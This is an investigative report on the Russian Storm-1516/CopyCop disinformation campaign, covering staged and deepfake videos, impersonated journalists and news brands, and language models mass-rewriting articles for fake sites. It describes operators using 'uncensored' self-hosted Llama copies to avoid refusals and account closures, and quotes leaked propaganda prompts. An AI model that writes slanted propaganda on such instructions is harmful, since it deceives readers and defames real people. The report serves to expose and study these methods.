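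The operators sometimes forge the apparent source of a story. In May 2024 they released a staged video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump, and used the logo and design of a Ukrainian Telegram channel to make it look as if the channel had published it first. They did the same in October with the story that Zelensky had bought Hitler's car, using a different Ukrainian channel. An American viewer would find an insult to Trump more believable if it seemed to come from Ukrainians.

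### Stock footage and real news clips

The cheapest videos use neither an actor nor a generated face. An editor opens with a short clip from a real broadcast, cuts to a voice-over, and fills the rest with stock video and photographs of the politician. Viewers identify the outlet from the opening and tend to assume that everything after it comes from the same place.

The narrator of the Burj Khalifa video accuses Zelensky of a purchase that none of its pictures show. Gwara Media compared the video with genuine Al Arabiya clips and showed that the narration and pictures had been combined.

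An AI detector that examines images may find nothing in this sort of fake, because every shot may be authentic and only the voice generated. The Center for Countering Disinformation's term "partial deepfake" suits such videos. But The Odessa Journal's *Russian Fake factory*, which relays the Center's count of 191 Russian operations, also includes entirely generated video among the "partial fakes", so the total doesn't show how much of the material was real.

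### From staged videos to AI processing

The first stories, in the second half of 2023, relied on people. Linvill and Warren, who had linked at least twelve fabricated stories to the campaign by December of that year, argued that popular video platforms had made it much cheaper to plant a story because they show viewers so little about where a video comes from. That applies equally to actors and deepfakes, and the operation was already cheap before it used AI-generated faces.

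VIGINUM finds that Storm-1516 has used AI faces and voices since at least February 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT—it's run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025), which reports NewsGuard's research, describes real people posing as whistleblowers in late 2023, then AI-generated personas and deepfake videos by early 2024.

The operators used AI and actors during the same period. They released the Bugatti video, which shows traces of AI, in July 2024 and a recording with Obama's cloned voice in August. A few weeks later they released the hit-and-run video, which features an actress. In October they used a deepfake against Walz and a video of a man tearing up ballots against the Pennsylvania vote. They seem to have chosen whichever method suited the story, since torn ballots are easy to film but the real Obama would not have recorded their script.

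VIGINUM estimates that people acted or recorded a voice-over in more than half of the 77 operations between August 2023 and early March 2025. This single figure combines a period with almost no AI faces and a year in which the operators had them, so it can't show how quickly the balance between actors and AI changed. It is equally consistent with steady use of actors throughout and with heavy use at the start and much less by the end.

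The main evidence for 2026 is Bloomberg's investigation. In their summaries of it, Meduza reports that AI processes the audio and video, and The Ukrainian Week mentions videos in which actors pose as whistleblowers. Both are probably right, because software can change the face or voice of an actor who was filmed.

This makes it harder to count actors. An accent used to be fairly good evidence of a human speaker, and a stiff face was a sign of software. If AI now smooths a real performer's accent, an investigator may mistake an acted video for a generated one. As generated people improve, investigators also become more likely to mistake generated videos for acted ones.

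The operators' borrowing has also changed. The hit-and-run story came from KBSF-TV, a station that didn't exist, as anyone who searched for it could discover. *NEW LEAK REVEALS HOW AMERICAN FUGITIVE HELPED RUSSIA INTERFERE* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter's summary of other outlets' reporting, says that before the American midterm elections of November 2026 the operators impersonated real local television stations and combined this with AI deepfakes. Because a real station does turn up in a search, readers have to search its reports to discover that the story isn't there.

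The Dougan files are a possible source on how the videos are made. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) describes them as messages, emails, documents, photographs and browser data from Dougan's systems. Correctiv checked samples and compared them with other data where it could, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the files. Dougan told NewsGuard that the leak was genuine, according to *Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026).

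The main AI described in the files produces text. Bernhard describes a program that Dougan developed to publish disinformation articles in bulk, and Wannenmacher adds that he used the chatbots Claude and Qwen to help with wording. This is hard to reconcile with VIGINUM's summary of the Washington Post's 2024 reporting, in which Russian military intelligence helped Dougan obtain a server for generating deepfakes as well as text.

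There are a few possible explanations. The source who supplied the files told Correctiv that they were incomplete, so material about video may be missing. Dougan may have stopped making deepfakes, or made few in the first place. Other people probably make most of the videos, and he distributes them. A 2022 message in The Insider's *Johnny on the spot* (2026) fits this last explanation, though it predates Storm-1516. Yury Khoroshenky, whom press reports later named as the operation's coordinator, sent Dougan links to two stories about American laboratories and asked him to post them on his Telegram channel, which Dougan immediately did. Bloomberg's reporting, as Meduza summarises it, names another possible producer, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights organisation linked to Prigozhin.

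### Which videos are wholly synthetic?

Fewer of the videos are AI-generated than the word "deepfake" suggests, at least among those investigators have described in detail. The Obama recording is the best example of a Storm-1516 fake in which AI probably generated all the speech, but it dates from 2024 and is audio only.

The recent videos most likely to be wholly synthetic are about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In October 2026 the research company Graphika attributed them to Storm-1516 and described them as deepfakes. They accused Talarico of sexually assaulting a student, almost the same accusation made against Walz two years earlier. But a deepfake can contain a real body, room or footage, so the label alone doesn't show that the videos are wholly synthetic.

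The Armenian video in which Nikol Pashinyan seemed to grope Emmanuel Macron on stage may also be AI-generated. Actors could hardly pass for two such familiar men, so it was probably made with AI or very heavy editing. But most of the scene could have come from a genuine recording of the two men together, with only the gesture faked.

Clearer examples of fully generated video come from outside Storm-1516. The Odessa Journal describes a video showing a slogan about banning the Russian language on the wall of Narva Castle in Estonia. Journalists found that the video was entirely AI-made. The article also describes clips of weeping Ukrainian conscripts made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Ukraine's General Staff pointed to unnatural speech and distorted clothing in the clips. The article presents these videos as part of Russia's wider production of fakes, separately from Storm-1516.

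The difference may come from the kind of story. A video of a weeping conscript doesn't have to name him and only has to convince people for a few seconds. Storm-1516 usually accuses one politician of one act, which requires a witness who can tell the story at some length and documents to support it. Generating all of that was difficult in 2024 but has become much easier, so the lack of confirmed examples from 2026 may partly reflect how seldom investigators publish a breakdown of what they examined.

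### Is it a "deepfake factory"?

Articles about Storm-1516 often emphasize its use of AI. Euromaidan Press calls it an "AI-powered fabrication factory", and another Odessa Journal article says it "produces high-quality deepfake videos". The word "factory" is partly accurate, because the videos follow a template, the operators release them in quantity, and AI fills the websites that carry the stories.

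"Deepfake" is much less accurate for the first year and a half. Most of the operations in VIGINUM's study used performers or narrators, and many of the documents and pictures needed only ordinary editing. "High-quality" doesn't fit that period either, since VIGINUM found the quality uneven. When NewsGuard named Dougan its Disinformer of the Year for 2024, it described the fabrications as fake local news reports and fake whistleblower testimony. That description is better because it identifies what the audience thought it was watching and is accurate whether the whistleblower was played by a person or generated by a program.

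In the opening summary of its study, VIGINUM says that Storm-1516 generally spreads deepfakes, along with videos of varying quality that "sometimes" feature amateur actors. The detailed chapter estimates the share with actors at more than half, so someone who read only the summary would get the proportions roughly reversed.

The description probably fits the videos of 2026 better, given Bloomberg's finding about AI processing and Graphika's about Talarico. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found "only marginal improvements" in CopyCop's methods in September 2025, but its examples are backup copies of websites and the use of openly available language models, so it is poor evidence about faces and voices. VIGINUM's estimate is still the closest to a count of which videos use generated, acted or borrowed material, and it covers only the period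 up to March 2025.

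## How are the fake journalists and whistleblowers made?

Storm-1516's operators usually attribute a story to someone who supposedly reported or witnessed it. They may invent a reporter or a witness (such as a victim or an insider), steal a real journalist's identity, or copy a real news outlet's logo and layout. They often combine these methods, for example by putting a real journalist's name on a counterfeit news site.

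### Invented reporters

In *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*, Sadeghi (2024) recounts finding the byline "Jessica Devlin" in November 2023 on an article about Ukraine's Azov battalion recruiting in France. The article appeared on DC Weekly, the imitation Washington newspaper. Devlin's profile described a distinguished career and a childhood in "the vibrant metropolis of New York", but she did not exist.

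Her portrait showed a real person, the Canadian author Judy Batalion, according to Maldita.es' *‘I found out I’d been impersonated months later’* (2026). In 2025 a site called The London Telegraph used the same trick in an article accusing Zelensky of a multi-million-pound corruption scheme. The article carried the invented name Charlotte Davies and a photograph from the X profile of Helen Brown, who writes about culture for the real *Telegraph*.

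Inventing a reporter this way takes a few minutes, and a language model could write the biography. The weak point is the borrowed photograph, as it was in the hit-and-run video. Software could already generate convincing portraits in 2023, but the operators probably used real photographs because these were easy to find and few readers would check them.

An invented reporter can't object to anything, and the operators can even make up his death, as they did with Mohammed Al-Alawi. But he also has no colleagues or earlier work, so readers have little reason to trust him. Some of the unfamiliar names on these sites belong to real people. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Maldita.es that the Foundation to Battle Injustice had recruited people from around the world who call themselves journalists, and that several of them worked at DC Weekly.

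Dougan had used an invented person long before DC Weekly. While he still lived in Florida, he created "BadVolf", supposedly a Russian hacker in Moscow, and released illegally recorded phone calls under that name. He told Sadeghi that he "needed to blame a fictional person" to keep federal agents away from him, but by March 2016 the FBI had linked BadVolf to him.

Dougan also seems to have used a false identity to produce evidence. In February 2023 a man claiming to be from the FBI phoned Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, and asked for help with an investigation. Dougan later played a recording of the call on YouTube as proof that NewsGuard worked for the government. Brill writes that the FBI traced the call to Dougan.

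### Stolen names, faces and voices

Robert Schmidt is a German freelance reporter who lives in France and has investigated extremism and multinational corporations. In March 2025, an editor in Eastern Europe wrote to ask him about his investigation of Olena Zelenska's foundation. Schmidt had never investigated the foundation, but months earlier the operators had used his name for a false story claiming that it supplied Ukrainian children to paedophiles in Western Europe.

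The operators had set up a YouTube channel in Schmidt's name with a single video, an "exclusive interview" with a supposed former employee of the foundation. Neither person's face appeared, so the operators needed no deepfake and no actor who looked like Schmidt. The sites DC Weekly and NetAfrica.net then published the story. According to UNITED24 Media, Gnida Project described a different set of fake articles as the first in which Storm-1516 impersonated real, living journalists, but Schmidt's case seems to be older.

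The operators sometimes choose an implausible author. The Record's *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation* reports that they published political stories on a fake site under the name of Romain Fiaschetti, who writes mostly about entertainment and sport for the French magazine *Public*. The magazine later found that the site had impersonated several of its journalists.

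The operators took more care when impersonating Jorge Liboreiro, who covers European Union politics for Euronews. In March 2026, a month before Hungary's election, a fake article under his name claimed that the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, had called Donald Trump a "senile grandpa". Liboreiro told Maldita.es that the subject and writing style were close to his own. A language model given a few of his articles could have imitated his style, but so could a careful human writer.

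Some fake videos use cloned voices of real journalists, but the best-documented recent examples aren't clearly the work of Storm-1516. In January 2026 Euronews reported that somebody had cloned its reporters' voices for videos blaming a Ukrainian refugee for a fire in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana. The picture was of a 2019 explosion in Poland. In July a counterfeit edition of the channel's programme *Europe Today* used an AI-generated voice to claim that $11 million had gone to Zelensky's parents. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) describes both fakes and says that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation attributed the second one to Matryoshka.

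### Copied news outlets

The fake BBC report about a stolen Cézanne in Zelensky's office is an example of media impersonation, which means publishing a fake under a real news outlet's name, logo or web address. Meduza lists it among Storm-1516's most recent operations in April 2026. Few people would have believed such an odd claim from an anonymous account, but a BBC logo makes it look as though professional journalists have checked it. Copying a logo requires neither AI nor access to the BBC.

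The operators can also copy an outlet's whole website, as they did with *Haaretz*, or give a site a name similar to a real outlet's. One of the French-language sites that NewsGuard linked to the operation used the address TVFrance2.fr, which resembles the name of the public channel France 2.

In November 2025, Storm-1516's operators created PageSix.now, which looked like the *New York Post*'s gossip pages, to claim that Zelensky had bought Bill Cosby's former townhouse for $29 million. Euromaidan Press reports that the story received 19.8 million views across 5,087 posts. That averages fewer than 4,000 views a post, so the total depended on heavy reposting.

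### NewsGuard's count of 906 fakes

NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, which its analysts Alice Lee and Madeline Roache published on 28 September 2026, is the largest count of media impersonation. It lists 906 articles and videos from March 2023 to September 2026 that falsely carried a real outlet's name and that NewsGuard attributed to one of three Russian campaigns, Matryoshka, Storm-1516 or Doppelganger. They impersonated 163 outlets in 21 countries.

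Euronews appeared most often, with 82 fakes, followed by *Libération* with 39, the French broadcaster BFM with 35, France 24 with 34 and the BBC with 30. The list also includes small regional papers such as the *Yorkshire Post*, and NewsGuard itself, with 25. France is prominent partly because of its coming presidential election, the subject of 85 fake reports, according to Observador's *Fakenews. Aumentam reportagens falsas nos media europeus atribuídas à Rússia* (2026).

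NewsGuard found 421 fakes between January and June 2026, compared with 44 in the same months of 2025, and announced a rise of 850 percent. It later said in an editor's note that this figure "may have overstated the uptick in activity", because its searches in 2025 were less rigorous. Some of the rise comes from better searching, but the published numbers don't show how much. The total of 906 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on comparing years, though it probably omits some fakes from 2025.

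Wannenmacher (2026) notes in *Russische Medienfälschungen* that the study attributes the increase partly to AI, which makes convincing fakes quicker to produce, but that the count doesn't show whether AI was used in each one.

It is also hard to tell how many of the 906 were Storm-1516's, because neither Wannenmacher nor Novaknown gives a separate figure. Both say that Matryoshka produces about a dozen crude videos a day, that Storm-1516 makes fewer and more elaborate fakes, and that Doppelganger has been much quieter since 2024. At that rate, Matryoshka alone would produce more than 2,000 videos in six months, about five times what NewsGuard counted for all three campaigns together, so the count must leave out most of Matryoshka's output.

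Bloomberg had identified just over 190 Storm-1516 stories by April 2026, many of which didn't use a real outlet's name. The operators therefore probably made less than a quarter of the 906 counterfeit reports, unless they regularly made several for one story. Their share of the audience is likely larger than their share of the reports, because NewsGuard says their fakes often reach tens of millions of views.

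### Invented witnesses and the accusations against Tim Walz

In October 2024, a month before the American presidential election, Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, faced false accusations of sexually abusing students. He had taught at Mankato West High School in Minnesota from 1996. The accusations seemed to come from several people acting independently. Storm-1516 appears to have made only some of them.

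The first accuser, a man called "Rick", appeared with Dougan on 5 October on RedPill78, an online show about the QAnon conspiracy theory. He said Walz had assaulted him in 2004, when Rick was an exchange student at the school. CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say* notes that his voice sounded altered.

Rick said he had come to Minnesota through a US government exchange programme, apparently from Kazakhstan. The State Department had no record of any such student from Kazakhstan in Mankato's schools between 2000 and 2020. Dougan then offered a visa and a certificate to CBS as proof, but the date of birth on the visa didn't match the age Rick had given, and the certificate had the wrong logo.

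Few people paid attention to Rick until 13 October, when an anonymous X account called Black Insurrectionist posted a clip of the interview. The clip had more than 800,000 views, according to WIRED's *Russian Propaganda Unit Appears to Be Behind Spread of False Tim Walz* (2024). The account also posted screenshots of emails from a second supposed victim, who said Walz had abused him after a concert in 1995. Its two dozen posts about Walz had more than 33 million views in total.

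X users soon noticed a text cursor in one of the screenshots, which suggested that somebody was still editing the "email". The date also had a comma that real emails don't normally have. The account claimed to have sent another message to the Harris campaign in August, but PolitiFact showed that it must date from after mid-September, because the screen included a later design of the campaign's website. The account had also claimed that Walz lost an earlier teaching job in Nebraska over the abuse, and offered school board minutes as evidence. Poynter (2024) reports that the minutes show Walz resigned to take the job in Mankato.

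Researchers have not linked Black Insurrectionist to Russia. AP's *The 'Black Insurrectionist' was actually white. The deception did not stop there* traced the account to Jason Palmer of upstate New York. Palmer said a friend mainly ran it, but he admitted helping to make the claims about Walz. The most widely viewed part of the affair therefore seems to have been an American forgery, although the account had used Dougan's interview to support it.

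The third accuser showed his face in a four-minute video posted on 16 October. He said his name was Matthew Metro and that Walz had groped and kissed him in a classroom in 1997. The X account that first posted the video used Metro's name but had mostly shared content about dogs. The video attracted little notice until a QAnon account reposted it some hours later. That post received 5.4 million views in 22 hours and then disappeared, according to The Washington Post (2024).

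A man called Matthew Metro had attended the school. Check Your Fact's *Did A Former Student Accuse Tim Walz Of Sexual Assault?* (2024) compared the video two days later with photographs of him and found no resemblance. The Post then found Metro in Hawaii, where he showed its reporter his driving licence and said he had never met Walz. "The teeth are different, the hair is different," he said of the man in the video.

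So the video's makers had stolen Metro's name and parts of his biography, but not his face. Descriptions of the video as a deepfake of the real former pupil are wrong on this point. The makers seem to have chosen Metro because details of his private life appeared to fit the accusation. Metro suspects they found those details on his old social media accounts. They got other details wrong, such as claiming that his parents, who are still married, had divorced that year.

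Nobody has identified the man in the video, and experts disagree about whether its makers used AI. WIRED ran the clip through several detection tools and concluded that AI had created it, as did Lead Stories (2024). Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found no sign of generative AI and attributed the distortions around the man's mouth to heavy compression. He called the video a "cheap fake", in which one man simply pretends to be another. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo also thought it was unlikely that the video involved a face swap or altered lips.

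Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia makes a detection tool, found strong evidence that somebody had altered the sound but thought the picture was probably real. His assessment fits best with the rest of the evidence. Lyngaas, reporting for CNN, wrote that the false material about Walz included manipulated audio, and an intelligence official quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) described "staged direct-to-camera videos" as a Russian tactic. The video most likely shows a real man whose voice was processed, possibly with AI.

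American intelligence agencies blamed Russia within a week. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), from the office that coordinates those agencies, says that Russian influence actors "manufactured and amplified" the false content about Walz. Linvill attributed at least two of the claims to Storm-1516. He recognised the video's style and the use of a new account to release it, and he thought Dougan's appearance with Rick was such an obvious clue that Russia might want people to notice it.

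More than 100 of Dougan's websites published the article simultaneously on 19 October. It cited Rick's interview, Black Insurrectionist's posts and the Metro video as if three unconnected sources had confirmed one another. Only the interview and the video had any known link to Storm-1516, so the operation had used a forgery that it apparently hadn't produced.

### Why a borrowed name helps

Readers have to decide for themselves whether an anonymous claim is plausible. When a claim carries a familiar name, many will rely on what they already think of that person or outlet and look no further.

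The name also passes a quick check. A search for Jorge Liboreiro finds a real journalist who writes about Hungary and the European Union. In October 2024, a search for Matthew Metro found a real former pupil of the right school, and many Trump supporters took this as corroboration.

Impersonating a real news outlet may also mislead AI search tools. In April 2026 a counterfeit *Le Point* article claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had deserted after medical treatment in France. By NewsGuard's figures, France had treated only 6,400. Three days after the article appeared, according to NewsGuard, Google's AI summary of search results repeated the 20,000 figure as fact, relying on a report that cited *Le Point*. Google says it couldn't reproduce the result.

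The Walz case complicates the argument. The supposed victim in the forged emails had no public name, yet the posts about him got about six times as many views as the Metro video's most popular post. Black Insurrectionist already had a large following, including Donald Trump Jr., and published many posts over several days. An established account can make up for a weak source, at least among people who want to believe the story.

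There is little direct evidence that impersonation persuades more people than an anonymous claim would. NewsGuard takes the increase in fakes as a sign that Russian officials think the method works, but Wannenmacher points out that this is NewsGuard's judgement and doesn't prove that the officials think so, let alone that the method works.

### What it costs the people and outlets named

Some time after the fake story about Zelenska's foundation, a source for Schmidt's report on Belarus hesitated to cooperate because the story carried Schmidt's name. Schmidt doesn't know whether others avoided him without saying so. This kind of damage is almost impossible to measure, but it is serious because freelance reporters depend heavily on strangers being willing to talk.

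Linvill says the operators usually choose working journalists who are not especially famous. This makes sense because a well-known presenter could expose the fake to a large audience within minutes, while Schmidt went months without hearing of it. Schmidt thinks the operators most likely found him on the internet, but he wonders whether his earlier investigations of Russian and Belarusian interference with Interpol made him a target.

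The use of deepfakes to impersonate journalists extends well beyond Storm-1516. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders collected 100 deepfakes that impersonated journalists from 27 countries over two years, and 74 percent of the victims were women. It warns of defamation, fraud and threats to physical safety.

People who aren't journalists have even fewer ways to respond. Metro had no newsroom to publish a correction for him, and multiple versions of the video were still online after X labelled it as manipulated. He called it an invasion of his privacy and worried that the accusation might follow him permanently.

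An impersonated outlet's staff have to find the fake, publish a denial and try to get the copy removed. *Public*'s editor-in-chief said the magazine would probably take legal action. Researchers quoted in The Star's *Hijacking news* (2025) also see the fakes as an attempt to weaken trust in mainstream media. Even a successful denial may weaken that trust, because readers learn from it that they can't rely on a familiar logo, even when the report is real.

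## How do language models fill the fake news sites?

Most articles on the CopyCop sites are real news reports from other outlets rather than invented scandals. A language model, an AI system that generates text, has rewritten them and often slanted them in Russia's favour. They mostly cover politics, crime and entertainment.

### Why the sites carry so much ordinary news

The ordinary articles help give the fictional outlets what Recorded Future calls "a layer of credibility". The American-themed sites have lifestyle and technology sections, which don't directly advance Russian interests.

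The filler also gives the operators a stock of sites to choose from. They register web addresses in batches and leave the sites idle, or set them to republish news automatically, until they need one to publish a fabricated story. On 29 January 2025 they registered 35 American-themed sites. When Recorded Future reported on them that September, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or appeared on social media. If the operators used one of the other 29, it would already have months of older articles.

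One of the planted stories accused Zelensky of using American aid to pay journalists to criticise Donald Trump. It appeared in March 2025 on a CopyCop site called Clear Story, with a document on forged presidential letterhead as evidence. Two of the new American sites then carried it. The story singled out Catherine Belton of the Washington Post, who had reported five months earlier on Dougan's work with Russian military intelligence. Dissent (2024) reposted her article as *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*.

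Dougan also seems to have wanted his sites to be more visible in search results. According to Wannenmacher, an undated document in the Dougan files explains how a steady supply of rewritten articles would achieve this. Dougan wanted Americans to think that far more people shared his views than did, which is a reason to run a hundred small newspapers instead of one large one. He hoped AI chatbots would pick up the articles too.

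In 2024, people apparently wrote the most important stories. That spring, Recorded Future distinguished a large volume of plagiarised news from a few "manually crafted" articles, such as one claiming that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, King Charles's former residence. By 2025, planted stories could also pass through a language model. That June, a site called Silver City News published an "exclusive" about a huge Russian attack that was supposedly coming. The article ended with a note that the rewrite was meant to summarise the original clearly and that its tone was "objective and factual".

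### From a real article to a slanted one

Mistakes like this let outsiders reconstruct the process. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) reports that the operators took articles, usually with their pictures, from Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, and Russian news sites. Some image files on the fake American sites had Cyrillic names, which Recorded Future matched to headlines on the Russian site Gazeta.ru.

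A language model translated and rewrote articles from other outlets for the fake sites. On 16 March 2024, for example, a fake local newspaper called the Miami Chronicle published an article saying that outdated NATO weapons were failing to help Ukraine. The article was a translated summary of a Gazeta.ru report, which had itself cited an American magazine, *The National Interest*. A note at the end said the summary was in a conservative tone, "as requested by the user".

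The instructions could be specific. More than 90 articles on a site called Great British Geopolitics included the same one, telling the model to take a conservative position against President Macron's liberal policies and favour working-class French people. All of them reused material from La Croix or TV5Monde. As Recorded Future explains, the operators probably attached a separate instruction to each source they copied, and the software applied it wherever the article ended up. That would account for an instruction about the French working class on a British-themed site, which had little use for it.

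Another leftover note contained instructions to portray Trump, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Russia, among others, favourably, and Democrats, large corporations and the pharmaceutical industry negatively. Articles produced this way are hard to refute because a model can keep every fact in a report and change only the adjectives, the order and the conclusion.

Sometimes the slant came from the choice of source. More than 300 articles about the war on the fake New York News Daily cited the Russian state news agencies RIA Novosti or TASS.

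Much of the last step, publication, appears to be automatic. Each site seemed to upload articles every 60 minutes, and by March 2024 the network had published more than 19,000, not counting those on DC Weekly. In June, a follow-up report by Recorded Future (2024) found that altered versions were appearing within 24 hours of the originals, under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists.

The Dougan files later confirmed the general picture from inside the operation. They include a simulation of his bulk-publishing program, and Bernhard calls that program the heart of the campaign. Wannenmacher adds that it filled more than 40 sites with thousands of articles and instructed the model to rewrite material from a pro-Russian perspective, whatever the subject.

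Dougan told the chatbot Claude that he produced 43,000 articles a month. Nobody has checked that figure, but it could be right. On the hourly schedule that Recorded Future observed in 2024, one site would publish 720 articles in a 30-day month, so 43,000 articles would take about 60 sites.

### From one site to several hundred

In late 2023, Clemson University researchers traced DC Weekly to an internet address belonging to Dougan, who told Sadeghi that he had nothing to do with it. His business in fake websites went back to at least 2022, since Hock found proof of payments for running them that year.

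The network grew quickly once it had a way to fill new sites. In March 2024 Recorded Future identified twelve sites technically linked to DC Weekly and the Miami Chronicle. By then Dougan admitted owning several of the new sites but denied they were part of a Russian operation. By the end of May, Sadeghi and her colleagues at the ratings company NewsGuard had found 167 sites posing as local American news publishers.

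The operators targeted Germany next. Before the election of February 2025, Recorded Future counted 94 German sites and Correctiv just over 100. The operators then turned to France, registering at least 141 new sites between February and June 2025, according to Recorded Future. Many had regional names, such as "Norman Journal" and "Ardennes Info Live". The operators also created a fictional fact-checking organisation, Truefact, with pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had never used before. With a language model, they could add Swahili pages without finding someone who could write the language. Some Truefact pages still displayed "The World Times", the sample title from the design template.

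Recorded Future put the total number of sites the operators had set up in 2025 at more than 300. There were probably fewer separate titles, because the operators had begun to host copies of one site at an address inside another so that the content would survive if a provider removed the original. The published list of French addresses includes more than 30 of these copies, which leaves roughly 100 different French titles.

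The operators invented most of these outlets, but in 2025 they began using the names of real ones more often. Euromaidan Press reports that NewsGuard dated the change to April and identified nine outlets whose branding the operators had used, including *The Sun* and the investigative group Bellingcat. In July, they imitated the broadcaster France Télévisions. Two days after registering the web address, they used it to claim that the French government had sold its controlling stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian deputy prime minister.

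A fake site that uses a trusted outlet's name needs less filler, but the real outlet has a reason to get it removed. If the name is invented, there is no real outlet to object, which may be why the operators kept creating such sites in bulk.

### Why the operators run their own models

In 2024 the operators seem to have used models from the American company OpenAI. Recorded Future found phrases such as "an AI language model" in the articles, along with other signs that made OpenAI's models the very likely source. These models run on OpenAI's own servers, so the company receives every request and can close the account of a customer who requests propaganda.

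By September 2025 Recorded Future had concluded that the operators were very likely running their own copies of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers. Meta lets anyone download these models and run them on any suitable machine. It doesn't see the requests, has no account to close, and can't take the files back. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse some requests, but other people have altered copies to remove the refusals and published them as "uncensored" models.

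Much of the evidence comes from Dougan. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. In June he told French media that he ran his own models, and the footage showed part of a program that used software for running such models. Recorded Future also found a login page for similar software at a web address linked to him.

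The evidence for particular models is much weaker than the evidence for self-hosting, which Dougan's own statements support. In February 2025 a fake American site published a stray comment, generated by its language model, that gave January 2023 as the end of the model's knowledge. Recorded Future looked for an uncensored model that roughly matched this date and Dougan's description. It settled on the two most popular candidates, Dolphin and Lexi, both altered versions of a small Llama 3 model. But language models are often wrong about when their training data ends, and popularity only makes these two reasonable guesses.

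Removing a self-hosted model's refusals can make it worse at following other instructions, and Recorded Future found signs that the operators struggled to get answers in the fixed format their software expected. The software has to separate the headline from the article. If the model adds a remark about how it did the work, and nobody reads the result, the software will probably publish the remark too. In June 2024 Recorded Future had noticed fewer traces of AI in the articles, apparently because the operators were reacting to publicity. The new examples from 2025 suggest that the operators had not solved the problem, or that their new models had brought it back.

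Dougan also wanted a model with Russian views built in. At the round table he said he had asked TASS for access to its articles so that he could retrain Western models on them. The Dougan files contain a request for Russian news archives for the same purpose, but Correctiv could not establish whether he sent it. There is no public evidence that he obtained the archives or trained such a model.

Dougan also still used some commercial services. According to Wannenmacher, Claude suggested wording for a planned European website that would be presented as a defender of free speech, and Dougan wanted the text to sound natural to French speakers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, could close an account used for this, but the bulk rewriting would continue because Dougan's program can do it with a model on his own server.

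### A study of 2,646 French articles

Recorded Future and VIGINUM both concluded that AI had rewritten the articles on the French sites. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Propaganda Forensics*. They gathered 2,646 articles from 84 of the sites, dating from December 2024 to December 2025, into a collection called PROPAGIA. They compared these with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the same year, written by human journalists for twelve sources belonging to the press group SIPA Ouest-France.

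PROPAGIA contains only what the researchers could still reach as providers took the sites down, so it isn't a random sample. The researchers call all 84 websites "impersonating", though most of the French titles in Recorded Future's list imitate newspapers in general rather than a particular one.

The fake articles were shorter than those in the real press, with a median of 14 sentences against 18, and they quoted people much less. On average, 32% of the sentences in each human-written article contained a quotation, compared with 11% in the PROPAGIA fakes.

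The researchers also used a program that scores objectivity from 0 to 1 by counting vague words, opinionated words and factual details such as names and dates. The fake articles scored 0.55 and the real ones 0.74. The fakes were also more negative, and became increasingly so towards the end. One fake article about thefts of expensive bicycles concluded that Macron's government had ignored the problem and so damaged an economy already in crisis.

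None of these measures can show that a machine wrote the text. A human propagandist could also quote few people and end pessimistically. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their two collections differ in several ways, because one is AI-written propaganda from dozens of fake sites and the other is human journalism from a dozen real ones. Any of these differences could affect the scores.

Repetition is a little more informative. After the researchers excluded exact duplicates, nearly 10 percent of the PROPAGIA articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 percent in the human-written collection. This is better evidence of recycling than of AI generation, though the researchers treat it as a second sign of the latter. A simple copying script would produce the same overlap, whereas a language model that rewrote an article for each site would tend to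 produce different sentences. The figure fits an automated system that rewrites a text once or twice and then uses it in several places.

### Prompt leaks

The most direct evidence of language model use is prompt leaks, which are instructions to a model, or the model's comments on them, that operators left in published text by mistake. Icard and colleagues used another language model to check every article for these leaks. It found them on 50 of the 84 sites and assigned each affected article just one of three types.

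In 115 articles, the generated text included remarks about the writing task, such as a note that the original article did not mention Macron. Another 81 were written as if by a professional, typically an expert with "over 30 years of experience" in some field. Most of these were on a single site and dealt with data breaches and online scandals. The remaining 42 were for French readers but contained English, from whole summaries to a stray word mid-sentence.

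Together these make up 238 articles, about 9 percent of the collection. The researchers call their figures approximate because they relied on one model and did not compare its judgements with those of human readers. The English category looks the weakest. One of its examples invites readers to subscribe and get the latest posts by email, which is also standard text in a common newsletter form for websites. The researchers may have collected it from the page around the article, in which case the language model did not write it.

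Other leaks leave little doubt. One article about Ghislaine Maxwell, Jeffrey Epstein's associate, opened with a ten-point checklist of how the model had followed its instructions. Some were ordinary editing tasks, such as isolating the original article's text and rewriting it in French so that it looked different but kept its substance. Another was to remove every mention of other media. The political instructions were to condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems and speak well of Vladimir Putin.

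The last instruction was not to write about anyone absent from the original, which is hard to reconcile with the required remarks about Zelensky and Putin in an article on Maxwell. According to its output, the model followed every instruction except the one about the economy, where it added some criticism even though the original did not discuss the French economy. The published article moves from Epstein to Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision". It reads very oddly, which suggests that the operators cared more about having text on the page than about persuading anyone who read to the end.

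The checklist helps explain some of the measurements. An order to remove other media would reduce quotations, and orders to condemn people would make articles more opinionated and more negative. Icard and colleagues cite this match between the orders and the measurements to argue that the differences come partly from the instructions. They did not test whether the articles praised Putin more than the real press did, or whether the model mentioned only the people in the original.

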